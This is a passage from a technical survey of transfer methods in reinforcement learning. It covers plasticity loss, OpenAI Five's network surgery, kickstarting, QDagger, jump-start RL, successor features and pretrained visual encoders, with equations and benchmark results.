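In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of initial training affects later fine-tuning. They trained a policy for a maze task on a fixed set of recorded data for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million updates, then let it continue learning by trial and error. All four versions started the second phase with similar scores. The longer the first phase had lasted, the fewer units were active and the less the agent improved afterwards. Agents whose first phase lasted one or two million updates hardly improved. The experiment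 used 20 random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but longer training may have changed the policy in other ways too, such as by making it explore less.

One remedy is to train a fresh network to reproduce the old policy's actions, with a random share of its units frozen until the second phase. The critic still starts from its trained weights. Across 16 tasks, this raised the total score by 35% with one learning algorithm and 20% with another. But with the second algorithm, the score for a running robot fell from 65 to 51.

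Loss of plasticity may also explain some of the poor transfer results on Atari. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* found that some transfers helped after 10 million steps of source training but had no effect or did harm after 200 million. The paper suggests loss of plasticity as a possible cause but does not establish it. Agarwal and colleagues suspected the same cause when they fine-tuned a simulated humanoid runner and its performance collapsed during prolonged training at all three learning rates they tried. Yet their Atari agents improved with fine-tuning after 200 million frames of source training, so a long-trained network can still get better at a task it has already learned.

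A short source run may not completely avoid plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with random noise in their observations and actions, and found that plasticity fell most early in training. Resetting parts of the network helped on the two harder tasks, but in the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of a policy's random actions, which affects how much it explores, strongly affects how much plasticity it loses.

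### Enlarging a trained network: OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned entirely by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. During its ten months of training, Berner and colleagues kept changing the game version, the agent's inputs and the network's size. After each change, they altered the trained network and continued training it instead of starting again. They call this procedure *surgery* and performed it more than twenty times.

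To add units to a layer, they made sure that the larger network initially behaved exactly like the old one. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. The new units get random incoming weights R and outgoing weights of zero:

Ŵ₁ = [W₁; R], Ŵ₂ = [W₂ 0]

The next layer multiplies the new units' outputs by zero, so z stays the same for every input. These zero weights can still change during training, because the correction to an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output, which is not zero. The incoming weights must be random because identical units would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

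This method does not work for a layer that feeds its output back into itself, such as the memory layer that makes up most of OpenAI Five. When OpenAI doubled that layer to 4,096 units, it gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill. OpenAI introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. Otherwise, the agent used a new action badly at first and adapted its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes.

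To check how much time surgery had saved, the team trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game and network, which took two months. Retraining from scratch after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, instead of the ten months training took with surgery, although the team would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also let the team move to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the championship match.

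But the second agent needed only about 20% of the computation used for OpenAI Five, 150 petaflop/s-days against 770, and won over 98% of games against it. Each approach was run only once, and the new run had a simpler training schedule based on lessons from the first. The new agent's advantage could also reflect lost plasticity in the older network or habits it kept from earlier versions of the game, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Berner and colleagues conclude that surgery is useful while a task is still changing, but see little need for it when the final task is known from the start.

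## Learning from existing policies without copying their weights

OpenAI could copy weights from its old Dota 2 agent into the new one because the two networks had almost the same design. A developer who wants a different kind of network or learning algorithm often cannot copy the weights, but can still run the old agent to get an action, or a probability for each action, in any state. Some methods use these outputs to help train a new agent. Others keep several old agents and choose among them.

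### Kickstarting

In *kickstarting*, the student practises the target task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with an added penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss

loss = L_RL + λₖ · H(π_T ‖ π_S), with H(π_T ‖ π_S) = −Σₐ π_T(a|s) · log π_S(a|s)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, π_T is the teacher's policy and π_S is the student's. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher does. The weight λₖ changes from one update k to the next and eventually reaches zero, after which the student learns from rewards alone.

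Suppose the gripper is around the cup, and the teacher gives "close" a probability of 90% and "wait" 10%. A student that gives each 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Matching the teacher would lower it to 0.33, the minimum. The student gets this correction at every step, even in episodes that never earn a reward. It is also corrected in states it reached through its own mistakes, which recorded demonstrations often don't cover.

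Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks such as navigating mazes and foraging for food. A score of 100 means human level on every task. The teacher was a small network that had scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames, and the student was a much deeper one. The student reached a score of 30 about seven times faster than the same deep network trained from scratch, 40 about 2.4 times faster and 50 about 1.5 times faster. It finished at 56.9, well above its teacher's score and also above the 51.9 reached from scratch.

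These speed-ups exclude the teacher's training. The student reached a score of 50 in 5.3 billion frames instead of 8.1 billion, saving 2.8 billion, but the teacher had used 10 billion. At that rate, using a teacher reduces the total number of frames only if at least four students learn from it, though a frame takes less computation with a small network. The method suits a laboratory that trains many versions of an agent on the same tasks, which is the use Schmitt and colleagues had in mind.

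How the imitation weight fades makes a large difference to the final score:

| Imitation weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
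| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, the schedules score almost the same. A student that never stops imitating stays near the teacher's score, and one that stops too late can finish slightly below an agent that never had a teacher. The automatic schedule came from *population-based training*, in which many agents train in parallel and the weaker ones copy the weights and settings of the stronger. Each score in the table is an average over the best three agents in a population. Since these agents copy from one another, the table shows little about how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

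The gains were larger with a separate expert teacher for each task. The student reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames instead of 8.14 billion, 9.6 times faster, and finished at 73.8. This comparison again leaves out the experts' own training.

Some of the gain came from transfer between tasks. In a game of laser tag against a single opponent, encounters were so rare that even an agent trained only on this version learned nothing. With three opponents, an expert did learn, and the student that imitated this expert mastered both versions. The automatic schedule soon cut the weight of the useless one-opponent expert to zero. In a maze task, the student also learned to remember the layout, though it saw only which actions the teacher preferred. Presumably it could not predict those actions without a memory of its own.

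Kickstarting helps less when the teacher's task was very different, since most of the teacher's advice is then wrong. *REPAINT*, an extension by Tao, Genc and colleagues (2021), in *REPAINT*, adds a selection of the teacher's experience. In each round of training, the teacher acts in the target task for a while, and the program computes what its steps earn under the target's reward. It then estimates the *advantage* of each step:

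A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it was than the student's usual behaviour in that state. The method discards steps whose advantage falls below a threshold, and the student trains on the rest in addition to the kickstarting loss. If the teacher learned to lift cups and the student must tip them over, reaching for the cup has a high advantage and lifting it has a low one, so the method keeps only the reaching steps.

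Tao and colleagues report that REPAINT generally shortens training, and that its advantage over other methods is largest when the source task is dissimilar to the target or only a part of it. The threshold depends on the size of the rewards, so a developer has to set it again for each task. Running the teacher also uses steps in the target environment, and a fair measure of the speed-up has to include them.

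### Letting the old policy begin each episode

The chain of 20 choices described earlier showed why a guide that handles the first part of an episode can save so much exploration. Jump-start reinforcement learning turns this into a training procedure. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed *guide policy* and a new *exploration policy*, and proceed as follows for episodes of H steps:

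1. Set the handover point h to H or close to it.
2. In each episode, let the guide act for the first h steps and the exploration policy for the remaining H − h.
3. Train the exploration policy on the collected steps with any standard algorithm.
4. When the two policies together score above a set threshold, move h earlier and repeat, until the exploration policy acts alone.

The guide can be a trained network, a hand-written program or anything else that picks actions. The new agent doesn't need the guide's weights or value function. This matters for algorithms that learn Q-values, because a policy alone doesn't provide any. When Uchendu and colleagues copied a trained policy and paired it with an untrained critic, the critic's poor estimates soon destroyed the policy's skill.

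They also prove a limit on how much training a simplified version needs. For tasks with S states and A actions, the gap between the learned policy and the best one after T episodes is at most of the order

C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

Here C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state at a given step and how often the guide does. Solving for T gives an upper limit on the number of episodes needed. This limit grows with the fifth power of H, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 32. Under blind exploration, going from 20 two-way choices to 40 multiplies the number of episodes by about a million. The guide may choose bad actions as long as it passes through the right states. If it reaches an essential state a tenth as often as the best policy does, the limit rises a hundredfold, and there is no guarantee if it never reaches that state.

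The experiments support the idea that a guide helps most when good data is scarce. In one, a simulated four-legged robot first learned from recorded steps and then practised in a medium-sized maze for a million steps. With a million recorded steps, adding a jump start to a strong existing method raised its score from 92.4 to 93.1. With 100,000 recorded steps, the jump start raised the score from 15.7 to 81.5, and with 10,000 it raised the score from 0 to 16.6. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, however, the jump start lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 with the full dataset.

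The gain was even clearer for a simulated arm that had to pick up any object from a table, using camera images. Its guide had learned by behaviour cloning from 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 19% of attempts. After training with a jump start, the new policy succeeded in 91%. The same learning algorithm without a guide, but with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, did not learn the task. With 20,000 demonstrations, the two methods were almost equal, at 95% and 93%.

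Uchendu and colleagues also tried choosing the handover point at random in each episode. Learning was slower at first but reached about the same final score, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the states the guide reaches and less from working backwards from the goal.

Each change of the handover point also changes the states in which the new policy starts. A replay buffer reduces the effect of this shift because it still holds steps from earlier stages. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn only from their latest attempts and have no such buffer. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the shift can make these algorithms lose what they have learned, and develops a variant of the method for landing a rocket.

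Uchendu and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train a guide that slows learning, for example by standing still in a maze. They also warn that the guide's biases can carry over to the exploration policy. The exploration policy's training may limit this, because it learns from rewards and its loss has no term for copying the guide's actions.

### QDagger and the removal of the teacher

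Agarwal and colleagues wanted to pass a policy on to an agent that learns Q-values, and then to do without the teacher. Their method, *QDagger*, builds on Dagger, an older form of imitation learning in which the teacher names the right action in states that the student has reached. A Q-network has no action probabilities of its own, so they derive some from its Q-values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

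The *temperature* τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the action with the largest Q. The loss is then

loss = L_TD − λₜ · E[Σₐ π_T(a|s) · log π(a|s)]

L_TD is the squared error that DQN normally minimises, and the other term is the same cross-entropy as in kickstarting. The student first learns from steps the teacher recorded, without acting itself. It then plays the game and learns from its own steps, while λₜ falls to zero.

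To compare methods, they trained a DQN teacher on each of ten Atari games for 400 million frames and gave each student 10 million, with the teacher's influence ending after the first 6 million. They ran every method three times per game and summarised each method's 30 runs by the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores. On their scale, random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

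| Method | Use of the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | None | About 0.39 |
| Rehearsal | Mixes its recorded steps into the student's training | Slightly above no teacher |
| Jump start | Begins each episode | No better than no teacher, sometimes worse |
| Offline pretraining | Supplies recorded steps to learn from before play | About half the teacher's score, then a small gain |
| DQfD | Supplies recorded steps, with a penalty for choosing other actions | Severe fall when the penalty ends |
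| Kickstarting | Gives action probabilities during play | Falls when the teacher leaves and stays below 1 |
| QDagger | Supplies recorded steps, then gives action probabilities during play | Above 1 |

QDagger was the only method that outperformed the teacher, and it did so in 75% of the runs. Its student trained on 10 million frames, 40 times fewer than the teacher's 400 million. Including the teacher's training, the first student required 410 million frames.

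Agarwal and colleagues suggest that kickstarting and DQfD lost performance because the Q-network has to serve two purposes while the teacher is present. The DQN loss pushes each Q-value towards the agent's expected return. The imitation term depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding ten to all of them leaves it unchanged. It can also push those differences away from their true values. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, the student matches it when their Q-values differ by τ · ln 9, or 0.22 at a temperature τ of 0.1. The true difference in return might be only 0.02, because the agent can easily recover from taking the worse action. An error of 0.05 in one Q-value doesn't change which action the student prefers while the gap is 0.22, but once the imitation term is removed, the gap shrinks towards 0.02 and the same error can make the student choose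 the wrong action.

This account is plausible but cannot be complete, since QDagger combines the same two kinds of loss. Kickstarting is QDagger without the first phase, and DQfD is QDagger with a cruder imitation term that ignores the teacher's action probabilities. The results therefore suggest that a student needs both early training on the teacher's data and an imitation term that uses those probabilities. Return length also mattered, as kickstarting's performance collapsed after the teacher was removed when it used one-step returns, but only dipped briefly when it used three-step returns.

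The other methods failed for different reasons. A student that learns from the teacher's recorded steps sees few of its own mistakes, and Q-learning has trouble with data that another policy collected. In the jump-start runs, the student took over in states that it might never have reached alone, so it didn't learn to recover from its own early mistakes. This is consistent with the good results on mazes and grasping, where the main difficulty is finding a rare reward. Many Atari games give points often, so surviving one's own errors matters more.

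Agarwal and colleagues compared QDagger with other methods on the same benchmark they used to develop it, which may make it look somewhat better than it is. But when they switched to another teacher, the ranking of QDagger, kickstarting and offline pretraining stayed the same, and QDagger also worked in other settings. They used it to pass a DQN's skill to a much deeper network with a better learning algorithm. The new agent overtook its teacher within 5 million frames. After 50 million, it scored nearly as high as the same design trained from scratch for 100 million, which saved about 48 hours on one graphics processor. For the first 10 million steps of a simulated humanoid running task, the student was ahead of an agent trained from scratch, which then caught up. In the balloon simulator, one student matched the teacher and another beat it, but neither did as well as a fine-tuned copy of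 the teacher.

The choice of teacher affects more than the student's starting level. Two teachers with similar scores but different training histories produced students of different quality, so the student's quality depends on something in the teacher's behaviour that the score does not measure. Agarwal and colleagues warn that undesirable traits of the old system could also carry over. For security, it matters whether these traits include the teacher's weaknesses to adversarial inputs, which scores on ordinary games cannot reveal.

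### Handing over control step by step

Kickstarting and QDagger change the student's loss. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) leave the loss alone and only change who acts. At every step, both the old policy and the new one propose an action. The program takes the new policy's action if either of two conditions holds:

Q(s, a_new) ≥ Q_best + ν, or U ≤ p · λᵏ

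Q is the critic's estimate, and Q_best is the highest estimate so far in the episode among proposed actions that set a record. The margin ν is a small positive number, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and k counts the steps since the episode began. In one task, p started at 0.8 and λ at 0.995, so the random condition initially let the new policy act 80% of the time at the start of an episode and about 6.5% of the time after 500 steps. This is the reverse of a jump start, because the new policy explores early in the episode and the old one usually finishes the episode. During training, p and λ both rise to 1, and the old policy no longer acts.

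The rule makes early failures less likely. Each time the first condition holds, the record rises by at least ν, so if the critic's estimates have an upper limit, this can happen only a finite number of times. The random condition allows an average of p/(1 − λ) steps in an endless episode, or 160 with the starting values. So after a finite number of interruptions, the old policy is in sole control, and if it can reach the goal from anywhere, the two policies together will also reach it. Real episodes end after a fixed time, so this argument explains the method's behaviour but does not guarantee success.

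Bolychev and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In one, a robot had to catch a moving treasure and then drive to a goal. The old policy was a short hand-written program that steered straight for the goal. All learning agents trained for 3 million steps, and the old policy withdrew completely after 2.7 million. The table gives success rates during the last 300,000 steps, with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, as the learning method:

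| Agent | Reached the goal | Collected the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 100% | 17% |
| TD3 from scratch | 32% | 99.9% |
| Residual TD3 | 76% | 99% |
| TD3 with gradual handover | 94% | 99.8% |

Residual reinforcement learning adds a learned correction to the old policy's action, so the old policy has to keep running after training. Gradual handover produces a final network that runs without the old policy. In the other task, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target without entering a contaminated area. The final network reached the target in 99% of episodes, compared with 76% for a network trained from scratch, and strayed far less deeply into the contaminated area than the hand-written program did.

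The new policy is less reliable at reaching the goal than the program it replaced, which never failed. The experiment also provides little evidence about training speed, because every agent trained for the same number of steps. The method's main practical benefit may be fewer failures during training, which would matter on a physical robot. The new policy reached the goal less often when the old one was removed too early, which limits how much the handover can be shortened.

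### Choosing among stored policies

Sometimes only the reward changes between tasks. A warehouse robot, for example, may face the same shelves every day while different goods become urgent. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that often lets an agent with several existing policies act well on such a new task without further training.

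The method describes each step by a list of numbers φ, the *features*, such as how many cups and how many plates the arm has just put away. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The weights w act as prices, and a new task is a new set of prices. For each stored policy π, the agent learns *successor features*, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

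ψ^π(s,a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …]

They obey the same kind of recursive equation as Q-values, so the agent can learn them with the same algorithms. The Q-value of the old policy under any new prices is then a simple product:

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w

*Generalised policy improvement* uses these values to choose an action. In each state, the agent considers every action and every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

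π_new(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a)

Suppose the arm clears two tables in turn and can take only one kind of item from each. The first table holds three cups and one plate, the second one cup and three plates. One stored policy always takes cups and the other always takes plates. In the new task, every item is worth 1 point, and γ is 0.9. At the first table, the agent compares four options:

| Action now | Policy followed afterwards | Discounted cups | Discounted plates | Value |
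|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cups | Cup policy | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Take the cups | Plate policy | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Take the plate | Cup policy | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Take the plate | Plate policy | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The highest value is 5.7, so the arm takes the cups. At the second table, the plates are worth 3 and the cup 1, so it takes the plates. It earns 5.7 in total, the maximum possible, while the cup policy alone would earn 3.9 and the plate policy 3.7. Neither policy would make both choices, but the arm makes them without any training on the new task.

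Barreto and colleagues prove that this choice is never worse than the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors. If no estimate is off by more than ε, then

Q^π_new(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The penalty can be large, since with γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 already allows a shortfall of 2. A further theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one for the new task, assuming that each stored policy was optimal for its own prices wⱼ:

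Q*(s,a) − Q^π_new(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length the feature list can have as a vector, and minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new prices to the nearest old ones. According to the theorem, an agent should do well if it has solved a similar task before, but the limit is often far above the actual loss. In the example, φ_max is 3 and the distance is 1, so the limit is 60, although the whole task is worth only 5.7 and the actual loss is zero. If the nearest old prices were 0.01 away, the limit would be 0.6. A follow-up by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, measures the similarity of two tasks by the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action.

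In the 2016 experiments, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. With successor features, its average return was more than double that of Fernández and Veloso's policy library, which had about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. The agent learned usable features from the first 20 tasks, so it did not need to know them in advance.

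A version with deep networks controlled a simulated two-joint arm. It trained on reaching four targets and also became good at reaching eight others. The result is weaker than it seems because the features were the distances to all twelve targets. During training, the agent therefore learned to predict its distance to the eight test targets too, although it was never rewarded for reaching them.

A developer can also use the distances between tasks' reward weights to decide which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only if its task is far enough from those already in the library. If the stored policies cover the range of likely reward weights closely enough, every task in that range has a close neighbour, and the theorem limits the loss on all of them.

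### Where policy libraries stop working

The choice among old policies depends on features that someone fixed beforehand. If the arm's features count only cups and plates, no weighting of them can represent a new goal of not spilling water. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as one of two main limitations. The other is that the method cannot produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. It looks one action ahead and then assumes that the agent follows a single old policy to the end, so it can miss a plan that no stored policy would continue. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the new reward to be any function of the features, not just a weighted sum, because its agents predict how often each combination of features will occur.

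The guarantee also requires the dynamics to stay the same. If the cups become heavier, the stored predictions of how many the arm will put away will be wrong, whatever the prices. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the loss when the dynamics change. The limit grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics, and reduces to the earlier guarantee when they are the same. They then train successor features that allow for such differences. So far they have tested these on a grid world, and the theory assumes the dynamics have a simple linear form.

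*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out that the guarantee also assumes a single decision maker, so it doesn't cover several agents working together. Suppose two robot arms share a table, and each has a stored policy that worked well while the other arm stayed on its own side. If both now switch to the policy with the highest predicted value, they may reach for the same cup. Each arm's prediction was correct for the other arm's old behavior, but the other arm has switched policies too.

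In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) tested how well a policy library works when the agent cannot act in the environment before starting the new task. Their system takes a written request, such as to find the fastest exit and collect gold on the way, and splits it into subtasks. It searches the library for policies whose descriptions match, ranks them with a model that predicts their returns, and combines the best ones by adding their Q-values.

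Adding Q-values is exact when γ is 0, because only the immediate reward then counts and each Q-value is one part of the new reward. With longer horizons, the sum can be too high. In the example with the two tables, taking the cups first has a Q-value of 3.9 for the cup policy and 2.7 for the plate policy, each under its own reward. The sum is 6.6, but the arm can earn only 5.7, because the sum includes both the cup and the plates on the second table and the arm must choose between them.

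The results on small grid worlds follow this pattern. With γ = 0, the combined policies earned about as much reward as policies trained from scratch, and sometimes more. An agent that considered only its immediate reward could still reach the exit, because the designers gave small rewards for each step in the right direction. With γ = 0.99, performance fell and depended more on errors in the estimates.

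For deep Q-networks, Vitenko and colleagues used the highest Q-value from any network instead of the sum. Each network's Q-values were still based on the reward it was originally trained on, so Barreto and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. The combined agents nevertheless performed nearly as well as agents trained from scratch, and on the larger grid they were ready in a small fraction of the time, not counting the time spent training the library. Trying every combination of candidate policies often took longer than training a new policy, but keeping only the best three for each subtask gave most of the benefit with a much shorter search.

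After kickstarting or QDagger, the developer can delete the teacher, but an agent that chooses among a library of stored policies keeps running all of them and follows whichever gives the highest value. If an attacker can make one stored network greatly overestimate an action, that network's output can determine what the agent does, even if all the others are sound.

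## Reusing pretrained visual encoders

Pretrained visual encoders are easier to find than teachers or policy libraries, which are available only if someone has already trained an agent on a related task. Developers can download encoders trained on millions of photographs or on videos of people handling objects.

Learning from images is much slower than learning from exact measurements. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2025) lists results for a standard algorithm on three simulated control tasks. After 100,000 steps, the algorithm averaged 816 points out of 1,000 when given the exact state and 121 when given camera images. An agent that starts from images has to learn to see and to act from the same rewards. If its visual features already contain the positions of objects, it only has to learn to act. The gap between the two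 scores is therefore roughly the most that a better encoder could gain.

### Attaching an encoder to a policy

Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, pretrained an encoder on about 700,000 images of people handling objects. They hid 75% of each image and trained the network to reconstruct the missing parts, which requires no labels. They then attached the encoder to a simulated robot as follows:

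1. The frozen encoder turns the camera image into features, which a small trainable layer reduces to 128 numbers.
2. Another small layer turns the robot's *proprioception*, here its joint positions and speeds, into 128 more.
3. A small network takes all 256 numbers and outputs a movement for each joint.
4. PPO trains everything except the encoder.

This agent did better on seven of eight tasks than one whose encoder had been trained to classify photographs, and on five it came close to an agent that received the exact state. Both encoders were pretrained, so the comparison shows that the kind of pretraining matters, but it doesn't measure how many steps pretraining saves over training from scratch.

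Freezing the encoder saves computation, because training doesn't have to compute weight updates for the largest part of the network. It can also save memory. Williams and Polydoros (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, stored 768 features per step in the replay buffer instead of the image, which made the buffer over 90% smaller. But when the encoder is public, anyone can download an exact copy of that part of the agent, which can help an attacker.

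Frozen features may also lack details that the task requires. The clearest figures come from robot policies trained by imitation. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained on 142 million unlabelled images, lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 77.2%. A randomly initialised encoder trained together with the policy reached 78.1%, so the frozen encoder's pretraining gave it no advantage. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), fine-tuning DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, instead of freezing it raised the success rate from 33% to 42% on one benchmark and from 30% to 49% on another.

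Developers who fine-tune an encoder often give it about a tenth of the learning rate of the other layers, so that early errors don't destroy its features. Some train only the encoder's last layers. *WireCraft* (2026), a paper on a simulator for handling cables, first adapts a DINOv2 encoder by behaviour cloning on recordings of an agent with access to the exact state. It then freezes most of the encoder and continues training with PPO.

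### Why studies disagree about the speed-up

An influential result in favour of pretrained encoders came from imitation learning. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze a range of encoders and trained policies on top of them by behaviour cloning. Every pretrained encoder beat one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. With an encoder that combined features from several layers, policies did about as well as those given the simulator's exact state, or better. Reinforcement learning was used only to produce some of the demonstrations. The study is good evidence that pretrained features reduce the number of demonstrations a policy needs, but it did not measure how many steps of trial and error they save in reinforcement learning.

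Part of the advantage also came from a weak comparison. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, repeated some of these experiments but randomly shifted each training image by a few pixels when training from scratch. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, this raised the success rate from 22% to 75%, while the best of three pretrained encoders reached 81%. In another hand task, it raised the success rate from 17% to 51%, above the best pretrained encoder's 48%. A small network trained from scratch was also competitive with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and DrQ-v2. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of frozen encoders at the time was that they needed less computation.

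Chance makes the remaining differences hard to measure. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 robot tasks. They ran the reinforcement learning experiments with six random seeds, then repeated one set with six new seeds. Most encoders' success rates changed substantially, one by about 25 percentage points, so even six seeds were too few to establish which encoder was best. Many comparisons between pretrained encoders and training from scratch use three to five seeds.

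The best choice of encoder also depends on the task. Williams and Polydoros found that an agent trained from scratch was best at pushing a small puck, while one using a frozen DINOv2 encoder was best at opening a drawer. They suggest that pretrained encoders work better with large, distinctive objects. In the drawer task, DINOv2 also received sharper images than the network trained from scratch, which may explain part of its lead. Some runs with pretrained encoders failed completely, and a large share of the agent's units in those runs stayed almost inactive, a symptom of the loss of plasticity described earlier.

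In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict future states and rewards, and uses these predictions to plan or practise. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested frozen encoders with two such algorithms on ten tasks. In most cases, agents trained from scratch learned just as fast or faster. Even encoders pretrained on images from the task itself did not help. Agents that predicted rewards badly tended to perform badly (a correlation of −0.66), whereas errors in predicting the next state were much more weakly correlated with performance (−0.22). The researchers' explanation is that pretraining on images alone does not train an encoder to preserve information about rewards.

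*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) found no speed-up from fine-tuning either. In a driving task, the agent trained from scratch took a median of 193,000 steps to reach 90% of its own best return, and agents with pretrained encoders took 218,000 to 312,000. In a grasping task, the figures were 729,000 from scratch and 559,000 to 750,000 with pretraining. None of the differences between the learning curves was statistically significant. The measure is imperfect because an agent that levels off at a low score can reach 90% of it early.

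Their agents did benefit when the scene changed after training. When the table had a new wood texture, the grasping agent trained from scratch did worse than one moving at random, while an agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder lost only 28% of its return. When fog, rain and darkness replaced sunshine in the driving task, the agent trained from scratch lost 87% of its return and the one with frozen DINOv2 lost 33%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder removed most of this protection. Schneider and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they tested new colours and sizes after training on many others, so their agents had already learned to cope with such changes. A robust encoder could save a lot of retraining for a robot that must work in many kitchens, but learning curves from a single kitchen would not show this benefit.

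Zhang and colleagues are an exception, since they found a large speed-up in model-based learning. They pretrained a fairly small convolutional network on photographs, froze its first three layers and trained the last one with the agent. On three tasks, the average score after 100,000 steps was 837 with the pretrained encoder and 459 without it. After 500,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 883 against 749. Across 16 tasks, it was only 828 against 803 after a million steps. Such an early lead would be hard to see in the training curves of Schneider and colleagues, which run for 3 to 5 million steps. However, this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also used different encoders and visual conditions.

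### Pretraining an encoder to predict value

An encoder trained by imitation only has to preserve the information needed to identify the demonstrated action, but a critic also has to judge actions that nobody demonstrated. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore pretrained the encoder as part of a critic, using 5 to 200 successful demonstrations of the target task. They call the method *Value Representation Pretraining* (VRP).

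Copying the whole pretrained critic rarely helps, although it would be simpler. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tried this on six robot tasks and found little or no improvement over a randomly initialised critic. The pretrained critic estimates returns for the policy that produced the demonstrations, and these estimates become outdated as the agent improves. Hung and colleagues discard the estimates and keep the features from which the critic computes them.

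Their critic trains on two losses. One, L_TD, is the usual squared error between a Q estimate and its target. The other, the *action-contrastive loss*, compares good actions with all actions:

L_AC = E[log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − E₊[Q(s,a)]]

E₊ averages over good actions, with half the weight on the demonstrated action and half on actions from a policy trained by imitation on the same demonstrations. The critic minimises L_TD + α · L_AC, with α set to 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the benchmark. An actor trains alongside the critic to choose actions with high Q-values, and the actor's loss also adjusts the encoder.

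Suppose there are three possible actions, only "close the gripper" is good, and all three have a Q-value of 0.5. Then L_AC is ln(3 · e^0.5) − 0.5, or 1.10. If the Q-value of closing rises to 2.5, the loss falls to 0.24. To keep the loss low in every state, the critic has to distinguish states where closing is good from states where it isn't. The same arm position can be right for grasping or slightly too far left, depending on where the cup is, so the critic has to use the image.

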